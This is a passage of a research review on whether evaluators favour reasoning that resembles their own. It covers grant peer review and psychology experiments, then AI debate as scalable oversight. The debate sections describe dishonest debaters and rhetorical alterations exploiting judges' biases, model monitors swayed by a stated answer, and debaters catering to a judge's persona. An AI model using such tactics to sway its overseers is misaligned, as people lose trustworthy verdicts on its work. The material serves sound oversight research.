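Committees were also better informed about close applicants. Every 100 additional citations to an applicant's research were associated with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding if the applicant had a close permanent member on the committee, and a 0.67-point higher chance if not.

Li points out that even an unbiased committee could fund close applicants more often than others of the same quality. Suppose a committee funds applications with an estimated quality above 80 out of 100, and the average is 60. A reviewer who knows little about the topic will keep most estimates near 60, and may give an application that deserves 90 only 70, which is below the cutoff. A specialist can recognise that it deserves 90. Resemblance would then raise trust in good work because the reviewer understands it better. To avoid mistaking this effect for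 bias, Li's full equation also adjusts for how selective each committee was.

### What excluding close reviewers would cost

A funder that excluded close reviewers to remove the bias would also lose their expertise. Li estimated that if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like any others, about 2.7% of applications would have had a different outcome, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published version, puts the loss in quality at around 3%. In the published abstract, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

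The choice is difficult because an expert's recommendation reflects both their information and their bias. In Li's model, U is the lowest quality worth funding and B is the personal benefit that a reviewer gets from funding their own area. The reviewer recommends unrelated work if its expected quality is above U, but related work if it is above U − B. If U is 80 and B is 5, the committee can't tell whether a recommended application from the reviewer's area has an expected quality of 78 or 95. If B is small, the committee should still follow the reviewer's advice, because most of the recommended applications will be good enough. If B is large enough, it should ignore the reviewer's advice on related work.

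The estimated benefit is therefore an argument against excluding close experts, but not against trying to correct their bias. The estimate also depends on citations being a good measure of quality. Citations come largely from the same research communities that supply reviewers, so if a whole community overvalues a certain kind of work, that work will also score too high on Li's measure.

### Why the two grant studies disagree

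Closeness between evaluator and applicant lowered scores at the medical school but helped applicants at the NIH, perhaps partly because the two studies defined closeness differently. The medical school study used shared keywords, which two scientists can have even if they think each other's work is worthless. Li's NIH study used citations, and a scientist who cites another's work has usually found it useful, though some citations are critical. Li's measure may therefore pick up mostly intellectual allies, while shared keywords also pick up opponents.

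NIH reviewers also knew the applicants' names. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 published experiments on peer review and concludes that knowing the author's identity changes reviewers' behaviour. For example, in an experiment Rebecca Blank reported in 1991, the *American Economic Review* accepted 14.1% of papers when reviewers could see the authors' names and 10.6% when they couldn't. Some of the effect at the NIH could therefore come from reviewers favouring particular applicants, although this doesn't show that reviewers favoured authors like themselves.

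Reviewers at the NIH also had more reason to support their own area than reviewers in the medical school's competition. An NIH grant averaged $1.7 million and could draw attention and money to a reviewer's whole area, while the competition offered $2,500 prizes for short proposals and a better chance of a later grant.

Group discussion is a less obvious explanation. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports field experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores for research projects after seeing other reviewers' scores. Whether those reviewers had similar expertise to the evaluators made no measurable difference. The evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones, so if close experts are the harshest critics, sharing scores should hurt close applicants. But an NIH reviewer can also argue for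 an application, which may have a different effect from sharing a score.

### Schools of thought and unwelcome results

Sociologists have looked more directly at whether reviewers favour their own school of thought. In a 1991 study based on observing British grant committees, Travis and Collins used the term "cognitive particularism" for decisions that depend on which scientific ideas the reviewers share with an applicant. They distinguished this from the favouritism of an old boys' network. A reviewer may support a proposal because the applicant belongs to the same school of thought, even if the two have never met or work at rival universities.

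Boudreau and colleagues cite Travis and Collins to support the idea that reviewers may favor proposals from their own school, but may also be hard on proposals in their own area that challenge an accepted theory. Both kinds of proposal would share keywords with the reviewer's work, so a study that measured closeness only by keywords might find little effect on average even if the reviewers were strongly biased.

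Michèle Lamont's *How Professors Think* (2009) describes similar preferences on panels that award funding in the social sciences and humanities. Lamont interviewed panellists and found that they often saw excellence in work that matched their own interests. But they also believed they should judge a proposal by the standards of its own discipline, which could restrain this tendency. Interviews and observation can show how panellists justify their decisions, but not whether the same proposal would have done worse with reviewers from another school.

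In a 1977 experiment, Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a psychology paper with the same experimental procedure but different results. The reviewers were much harder on versions whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. They also rated the procedure in those versions as worse, even though it was identical.

Yeadon and colleagues' model monitors were similarly swayed by what they had been told about the answer. It can be reasonable to suspect a surprising result, since an undetected flaw in the experiment might be the most likely explanation. But a reviewer who looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will miss the same flaws in welcome ones.

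### The missing test of method

None of these studies isolates a preference for a shared method. Mahoney kept the method the same and changed the results. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga compared expertise in different areas of law, which are topics rather than methods. The medical keywords that Boudreau and colleagues used cover methods as well as diseases, so a reviewer could be close to a proposal in either. The citations that Li used could reflect a shared topic, a shared method or respect for the applicant.

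An election among economists bears a little more directly on the question. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga mention a 2001 study by Hamermesh and Schmidt of how the Econometric Society chooses its fellows. Theorists were more likely to be elected than econometricians with similar records. Hamermesh and Schmidt suggested that many voters were theorists and preferred candidates like themselves. Theory and econometrics differ partly in method, but they also address different questions, and voters knew the candidates by name.

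Some journals have tested adding a methods specialist to the usual reviewers. Boudreau describes a 2007 trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, in which adding a statistician improved revised papers by 5.5 points more on a scale of reporting quality than ordinary review did. In a 2025 trial at three *BMJ* journals, editors invited librarians who specialised in literature searches to review papers that summarised existing research. The rejection rate for these papers was 13.8 percentage points higher than for papers without an invited librarian.

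The second result fits the finding that close experts are stricter, although here the expertise was in method rather than topic. But the specialist was also an extra reviewer, who might have found more problems whatever their training. Neither trial compared papers that used the specialist's preferred method with equally good papers that used another, so the trials don't show whether a statistician who is strict about bad statistics also favours one sound statistical approach over another.

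## People judging arguments that resemble their own thinking

Studies of reviewers can't easily isolate a shared way of thinking, but psychologists have tried to measure ways of thinking directly. They got better evidence by showing people their own arguments in disguise. This evidence suggests that people care more about whether they agree with an argument's conclusion than about whether the argument resembles their own reasoning.

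### Whether psychologists can measure a style of thinking

A person's cognitive style, or habitual way of processing information, depends partly on their environment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Classifying cognitive styles across disciplines*. In *Styles of Thinking as a Basis of Differentiated Instruction*, Sternberg and Zhang use "thinking style" for a preference about how to use one's abilities, rather than an ability itself. A person may enjoy coming up with new ideas, for example, without being good at it.

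These preferences have proved difficult to measure. In *Should we be using learning styles?*, Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004) counted 71 models in the overlapping field of learning styles, 13 of which they considered major. They found very few robust studies of whether using these models improved teaching.

One of the 13 is Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis, a computer test that times people's answers to simple questions. It labels people "imagers" if they are relatively quick to judge whether two things are the same colour, and "verbalisers" if they are relatively quick to judge whether two things belong to the same category. The test also compares people's speed on two other tasks, matching complex figures and finding a simple shape inside a complex one. This is meant to separate people who see the whole from people who see the parts.

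Rezaei and Katz (2004), in *Evaluation of the reliability and validity of the cognitive styles analysis*, gave the test to 154 people in three groups, then again a week or a month later. Scores from the two sittings correlated at only 0.30 to 0.45 for the first comparison and 0.42 to 0.55 for the second. Austin, Peterson and Deary (2003), in *The reliability of Ridings Cognitive Style Analysis test*, gave 50 people the original test and a new parallel version. Correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.07 to 0.36.

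Low reliability is especially damaging to research on whether two people's styles match. Suppose a test with a retest correlation of 0.4 divides people into two equal groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of people will land in the same group the second time. But a teacher and a pupil can each change groups, so if both are retested, their classification as matched or mismatched will stay the same only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

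Rezaei and Katz also point out that parts of the test resemble items in intelligence tests. A researcher using such a test might find that successful pupils "think like" their teachers only because both are good at finding hidden shapes.

Other researchers use questionnaires, which have a different weakness. Pashler, Bjork and colleagues (2015), in *Comment on Sternberg’s Review of Zhang*, accept that people hold fairly consistent beliefs about how they learn best, but argue that these beliefs may be wrong. They say that to justify teaching by learning style, researchers should classify learners, randomly assign them to different teaching methods, give everyone the same final test, and find that the best method depends on the learner's style. Sternberg replied that randomised trials suit only some questions, and that a measure of style is useful if it helps predict educational outcomes after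 allowing for ability and other factors.

### Teachers and pupils who think alike

Robert Sternberg's theory describes 13 thinking styles. "Legislative" people like to devise their own way of doing things, "executive" people prefer to follow instructions, and "judicial" people like to evaluate. In the 1990s, Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested whether pupils do better when they share their teacher's style.

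Viadero (1995), in *Intelligence Report*, describes a study of 28 teachers from four kinds of school. The teachers rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I like to follow instructions when I am teaching". Different teachers rated each pupil's style on two occasions, and the pupils also rated themselves. Pupils did best with teachers who shared their style, whether legislative, judicial or executive.

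Sternberg and Zhang describe this as the third in a series of school studies, after one of 85 teachers and one of 124 pupils aged 12 to 16. They report that pupils with matching styles performed better and received better evaluations, "independent of actual level of achievement". Neither they nor Viadero says how large the effect was, so it could be anything from a few marks to a whole grade.

In an essay for *Inside Higher Ed*, Sternberg adds that teachers overestimated how much their pupils shared their styles. He thinks they were probably unaware of favouring similar pupils. But the overestimation may also mean that teachers come to see pupils they think highly of as similar to themselves. If the teachers who graded the pupils also rated the pupils' styles, good grades could have produced some of the apparent matches.

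In a Greek study reported by The Psychologist, 19 teachers and nearly 200 of their pupils disagreed about whether the pupils preferred to learn by seeing, hearing or doing. These are sensory preferences rather than thinking styles, but the disagreement is another reason to doubt teachers' impressions, although it may have been the pupils who were wrong. Either way, a study's conclusions about matching could depend on whose ratings it used.

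Pupils who share a teacher's style may also learn more, in which case they deserve their better grades. Sternberg, for example, taught his statistics course algebraically. When he explained one technique geometrically instead, many of the students he had considered strong struggled, and many he had considered weak understood it easily. He concluded that he had confused students' ability with how well his teaching suited them. The first group may have produced better work under the algebraic teaching, in which case an impartial examiner would also have given them higher marks.

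Favouritism would be easier to detect if teachers with different thinking styles marked the same anonymous work by pupils they had never taught. The later studies don't do this. Rahmanian, Bigdeli and Talehpasand (2015), in *Relationship between Student-Teacher Thinking Style Match/Mismatch*, studied 150 students and 30 professors at an Iranian university. Mismatches on the conservative and legislative styles helped predict academic achievement, but achievement can reflect learning as well as generous marking. *Revisiting the concept of 'style match'* (2013) examined which teaching approaches students in Shanghai and Hong Kong preferred. The students' styles partly predicted their preferences, but they were also open to approaches that didn't match.

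### People who reject their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) gave people back their own reasoning, so they didn't need to measure style. In their first experiment, 237 people in the US solved five short logic problems online and explained their answers. In a problem of this type, a shop sells apples and other fruit, and none of the apples are organic. The valid conclusion is that some of the shop's fruit isn't organic, but a tempting mistake is to conclude that none of it is.

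The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer beside a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other argument.

For the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the answers. Suppose Maya had written that none of the fruit is organic because none of the apples are. She now read on the screen that she had answered "some of the fruit isn't organic", and that another participant had given her real answer and argument. If Maya kept the "some" answer, the researchers counted her as rejecting her own argument.

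When Trouche and colleagues explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, although only about a third of these could identify the altered problem. The researchers excluded everyone who said they had noticed. The remaining participants rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones.

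People might do better simply because they are seeing a problem again, so in a second experiment, 174 new participants gave a quick answer, then returned to the problem to justify or change it before the stage with the swap. When asked to justify their quick answers, those who later missed the swap abandoned 24% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, so writing an argument didn't help them find their mistakes. But when the same arguments seemed to come from someone else, they rejected 69% of those for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones.

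This comparison isn't quite fair, because participants saw no alternative answer when they justified their own in the earlier stage. After the swap, those who had been wrong saw the valid answer, labelled as theirs, and may have found it easier to recognise a right answer than to think of one.

Discover's article about the research, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, also points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be better at the logic problems, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they didn't recognise their own words, but not why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones. Still, the results may not apply to more careful reasoners.

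Participants in the experiment rejected more than half of the disguised arguments, even though each one had the participant's own wording, strategy and mistakes. This suggests that resemblance alone is not enough to make people trust an argument.

Resemblance might still have helped a little. The other arguments in the experiment came from the researchers, not from participants, so there was no good measure of how often people would reject a stranger's arguments of the same quality. That rate might have been 65%.

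The swap also made Maya believe two things at once, that someone else had written the argument and that she had given a different answer. She may have kept "some" out of loyalty to an answer she thought was hers, without finding a flaw in the argument. Loyalty alone would have led people to reject good and bad arguments equally often, so it can't fully explain the results, but it could have raised both rejection rates.

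Trouche and colleagues propose that people examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whether or not they wrote it, and more thoroughly when they disagree. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they greatly trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect their ratings. This makes it more likely that disagreement, rather than the change of author, made people critical after the swap. But a trusted source is still someone else, and nobody in that experiment was defending an answer they believed they had already given.

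### Arguments for conclusions people already believe

Psychologists call the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true "belief bias". The standard experiment is by Evans, Barston and Pollard, who published *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* in 1983. They asked people whether conclusions followed logically from two premises, and varied both the logic and how believable the conclusions were. People accepted these shares of the arguments:

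| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

People accepted far more invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion. They also seemed worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, since their acceptance rates for the two differed by only 18 percentage points when the conclusion was believable, compared with 46 when it was unbelievable. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued instead that belief mainly makes people more willing to answer "valid" and doesn't make them worse at logic. On either account, an overseer with this bias would accept more bad arguments, but if Dube and colleagues are right, a stricter threshold for accepting arguments with believable conclusions could correct much of the bias.

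Belief also affects how people judge evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that supported their view was better conducted. The researchers switched which method went with which result for half of the participants, so the methods can't explain the difference.

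Lord and colleagues also reported that both groups' attitudes became more extreme, but this finding has held up less well. When Miller, McHoskey and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, people again preferred the study that agreed with them. Many also said their attitudes had hardened, but comparing their attitudes before and after didn't show this.

A shared conclusion can make advice more influential too. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) had people estimate the dates of historical events, see several other people's estimates and then revise their own. The participants tended to ignore the estimates furthest from theirs. Someone who thought a treaty dated from 1850 might consider estimates of 1840 and 1865 but disregard one of 1920. This can be sensible for people who know the subject, because an estimate far from theirs is probably wrong. But people whose own estimates are badly wrong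 will ignore the accurate ones.

None of these experiments varied how an argument reached its conclusion. In ordinary life, people who share an argument's method tend to share its conclusion too. A person who would average the speeds in the cyclist problem will agree with both Solution C's method and its answer of 25 km/h. They may seem to trust C because it reasons as they do, when an unfamiliar argument for 25 km/h would have convinced them just as well.

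### Statements that are easy to read

People may also trust a statement more because it is easy to process, a quality psychologists call "processing fluency". Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true.

This looks like the human version of model judges' preference for low-perplexity text, but the experiments differ too much for a close comparison. Reber and Schwarz changed how legible the words were but not the wording, whereas perplexity depends on both the wording and the model. Clear print is easier for nearly everyone to read, so the result doesn't show that people favour sentences phrased as they would have phrased them. An experimenter could test this by learning how each person tends to phrase things, then showing people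 the same statements in each other's phrasing.

### Where people and models are comparable

In their study of verifiers, Lu and colleagues say that people, like models, tend to think a solution is more likely to be correct if it resembles their own reasoning. But the only research they cite about people is a 1998 paper by Joachim Krueger on self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself too favourably. Its title, *Enhancement bias in descriptions of self and others*, refers to describing people, which is quite different from judging solutions.

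The better evidence shows only that people are more lenient towards an argument if they already accept its conclusion, and that they often fail to correct their own bad arguments until these appear to come from someone else. People who reason alike will often reach the same conclusion, so Lu and colleagues' description may be right in practice. But the experiments don't show that people judge an argument more favourably for its familiar strategy or style when the conclusion is the same.

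People and models match most closely in how belief about a conclusion affects their assessment of the steps. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors flagged far fewer flawed physics solutions when told the wrong answers were correct, much as people accept more invalid arguments for believable conclusions. But the instructions differed. Belief-bias researchers usually tell people to judge only whether the conclusion follows, so relying on belief is clearly a mistake, whereas the monitors had some reason to rely on the answer they were given.

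The swapped-argument experiment also resembles those by Khullar and colleagues, in which models judged their own actions more harshly in a fresh context. In both cases, the judge and the text stayed the same while the apparent source changed. But only the people also saw a false record of having chosen something else, so the model results are better evidence about the effect of the source alone.

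In an experiment closer to the human one, Mahbub and Feng found that stronger judge models were more likely to choose a rival's correct answer if they had written the argument for it themselves. This doesn't necessarily contradict people's rejection of their own disguised arguments. The models chose between two arguments, and the experimenters could compare their choices with and without the models' own wording. Trouche and colleagues had no equivalent comparison, so people might also find an opposing answer more convincing in their own words, even if they still reject it most of the time.

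## Judging debates between AI systems

In the experiment with disguised arguments, people rejected many of their own bad arguments when these seemed to come from someone who disagreed with them. An overseer who shares a model's mistake has no such disagreement to make them look for it. Debate, a method of scalable oversight, is meant to provide that disagreement. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right.

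### How debate is meant to help a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

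In the cyclist problem, one debater might defend 25 km/h by averaging the two speeds. The other could reply that this speed doesn't fit the travel time. The judge would then only have to check one division rather than solve the whole problem.

The same approach can shrink much larger questions. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points it out. Repeating this about 20 times, each time on the half with the wrong count, leaves a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

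Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to fast computations can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof assumes that the judge gets the final check right. In a real debate, the judge must also recognise a flaw when an opponent exposes it, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might not. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, belief bias may stop the judge from accepting any refutation.

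*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes two ways a judge's bias could affect a debate. A biased judge who adjusts once someone reveals the bias could still reach the right verdicts. But a judge who won't accept evidence against a favoured view would reward debaters for exploiting that view. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability, though Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition and don't know whether people are above it.

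In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them picked the dishonest expert after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't realise what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding.

### Early experiments with people and models as judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The debaters were mostly members of a university debating team, but GPT-4 took their place in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters.

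Both teams compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer of two:

| Study | Judge | Debaters or adviser | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
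| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test unaided judges, but nearly all of their judges began by rating the two answers about equally likely. Debate beat the single adviser in three of the four comparisons. GPT-4 debated poorly in the other comparison, often repeating passages it had already quoted.

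Consultancy is easy for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it can cause automation bias, where judges defer to an automated adviser. The comparison with no help also favors debate here, because any debater who quotes the story gives the judge information that the unaided judge lacks.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) removed that advantage in some of its tests. For questions about maths, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides before four judges. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than when it answered alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate.

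Judges' tastes don't seem to have caused most of the errors in the human debates. Michael and colleagues examined every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen, and could assign more than one cause to each. In 46%, the honest debater used the evidence poorly. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in 8%, and other superficial behaviour decided the verdict in 13%. But these judges had no strong prior views about the stories, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a debater must change a judge's mind.

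### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. As in the earlier studies, the adviser argued for the right answer half the time.

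| Participants | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

The abstract reports a benefit from debate of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after hearing one adviser. Compared with their initial accuracy, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The reported benefits differ because the single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate.

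The two groups were also about equally accurate at the start, which suggests that many of the claims didn't depend on the beliefs that divided them. People's confidence in their first answer is a better test of prior belief. After three rounds in which one debater argued against their answer, 62% of the participants who began wrong with low confidence corrected it, though this figure probably rests on only 13 cases. Among those who began wrong with high confidence, 33% corrected their answer.

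Debate protected correct beliefs better than a lone adviser did. After a debate, 13% of confident judges who started out right changed to the wrong answer. About half of all judges gave up a correct first answer when a lone adviser argued against it. But a lone adviser who argued for the truth corrected 75% of wrong first answers, so debate protects against a dishonest adviser but loses some of the benefit of an honest one.

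### Changing how one side presents its case

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation could sway human judges regardless of which side was right. They had models debate whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty in each of four detective stories. The innocent suspect was the one readers had most often thought guilty. In 64 of the 68 debates, they altered one side's presentation in one of four ways, each meant to exploit a known bias in human judgement. The altered side was the one accusing the culprit in half of these debates.

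Each of 369 people judged one debate. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a side would otherwise have won half the time, altering it would raise that to about 59%. The estimates for the four types of alteration ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that presentation affected verdicts, but not good evidence of which aspect of presentation mattered.

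Liu and colleagues had also selected the debates for their effect on judges. Six models judged each altered debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of unselected debates written in these ways. But training would also reinforce whatever worked on a judge, so the selected debates may be a fair guide to what a trained debater could write. The result also suggests that arguments chosen to sway models can sway people.

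The experiment provides less evidence about whether an opponent could have undone the effect, because Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the original argument and couldn't draw attention to the changes.

The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a rhetorical device may have led them to discount it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

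The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each story, and each order was used for only two stories, so the two in which the accusing side spoke second may just have been harder. Overall, the judges were right only about half the time, so the debates gave them little help in finding the culprit.

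### Whether an opponent can offset a judge's taste

If debaters can win by pleasing the judge, training could teach them to do that instead of telling the truth. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that training through debate could make an AI system safe. One of its four main claims is that a model that does well at debate must be mostly honest. This claim would fail if judges rewarded a style that works as well for lies as for the truth.

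There is a reason to hope that this won't happen, which is that both debaters can adopt the same style. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that the first of two players wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. Suppose that arguing for the truth is worth 100 points. The honest debater then wins 64% of the time. If the dishonest debater alone adopts a style that the judge likes, and this is also worth 100 points, the honest debater's chance falls to 50%. Once the honest debater adopts the style too, it returns to 64%. The opponent hasn't corrected the judge's taste, but the taste no longer affects who wins.

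Khan and colleagues found results that fit this account. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that GPT-4 Turbo found most persuasive. When they did this for both debaters, judges became more accurate, including judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection. When they did it for a single adviser, judges became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found no such gain when they chose the best of four versions. Both teams selected among finished arguments instead of training the debaters to win, so neither study shows what debaters would learn over long training.

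Khan and colleagues imposed a word limit because their model judge preferred longer arguments. Without a limit, both debaters could have written at length and neither would have gained an advantage, but the judge could more easily have missed the important point. Even when two debaters cater equally to a judge's preferences, they can make the verdict worse if style replaces evidence.

Some of the things a judge likes are available to only one side. A debater arguing for 24 km/h can use the judge's favourite phrases but can't average the two speeds, because that gives 25. If the judge trusts averaging, only the dishonest debater can appeal to that trust. The honest debater has to show that the method is wrong and rely on the judge to follow the demonstration. Debate should therefore work better when the judge favours certain wording than when the judge shares an error with one of the debaters.

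The first debate experiment contains a simple example of this problem. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was 59.4% accurate with randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% accurate when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them. But the remaining errors were concentrated on particular digits. The dishonest player could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the rules let players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't point to the gaps that an 8 would have filled.

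Debaters might also cater to a judge by choosing which answer to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models tended to choose the position that matched the judge's stated persona rather than their own prior beliefs. The original debate proposal allows both debaters to give the same answer, so if both choose the one the judge already favours, nobody argues against it. Most experiments avoid this by assigning the debaters opposite sides.

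When debaters are assigned fixed sides, knowing the judge's views may have little effect on the judge's accuracy. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Both debaters had the same information about the judge, so any advantage from tailoring their arguments may have cancelled out.

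If AI judges have a taste that any model can satisfy, it would matter more in a debate between a model and a person than in one between two models. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had strong model judges rate debate speeches. All five judges, including a Claude and a Llama model, scored GPT-4.1's speeches higher than those of human expert debaters. They gave very low scores to speeches by the much older GPT-2, so they didn't favour machine-written text in general. GPT-4.1's speeches may have been better, but no people rated them, so the scores could also reflect a taste that the judges share.

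### Judges from the debaters' own family

Khan and colleagues point out that when two copies of one model debate each other, a judge that likes the model's style should like both sides equally. In their own debates, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes judged two copies of itself. They also ran a tournament between different models and saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its abilities would suggest, and they speculate that the judges preferred models from their own family. Neither team tested for this preference directly.

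In Rahman and colleagues' study, whether the judge was the same model as the debaters made no obvious difference to its accuracy. In debates between copies of GPT-4o without personas, GPT-4o judged 69.8% correctly and Qwen2.5 7B judged 70.7% correctly. Kenton and colleagues' results are less reassuring. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5, the one judge not made by Google. But that is a single judge, and there are other explanations. For example, debate may have helped Gemini 1.5 Pro less because it was judging copies of itself, which probably had little information that it lacked, and half of their arguments supported the wrong answer.

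*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. One copy of a model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

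Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves every answer therefore scores badly, even if most answers are correct.

| Debaters (share of problems they solve alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change in the judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B (74%) | Qwen3.5 35B (65%) | +14.0 |
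| Qwen3.5 35B (65%) | Qwen3 4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (68%) | GPT-OSS 20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. A judge can therefore benefit from debate even when it is related to the debaters. But every judge was related to its debaters, so the experiment can't show whether an unrelated judge would have done better.

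The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debaters didn't predict where debate would help. Qwen3.5 35B and GPT-OSS 20B were each about 9 points behind their debaters, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked the answer much less often once a critic was involved and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A judge that doesn't check an objection can't tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the assumption that judges recognise an exposed flaw can fail in practice. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

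Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds didn't make model judges more accurate. The benefit so far seems to come mainly from hearing a second opinion rather than from the gradual narrowing of a dispute that Irving et al. had in mind.

The critic was another copy of the model that wrote the answer, so it may have missed errors it would have made itself. Lu and colleagues' results on verifiers suggest that a critic from another model family might catch more of them, but none of the five pairings included one.

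## What the bias does to oversight and what reduces it

A small bias toward familiar reasoning may hardly matter when a judge scores a single answer, but it can have a larger effect when developers use the judge to pick the best of many answers, either to give to a user or to train the next model on. This is because the highest-scoring answer usually owes part of its score to the judge's preferences. Possible remedies range from giving the judge clearer instructions to replacing it with a mechanical check.

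### How selection enlarges a small bonus

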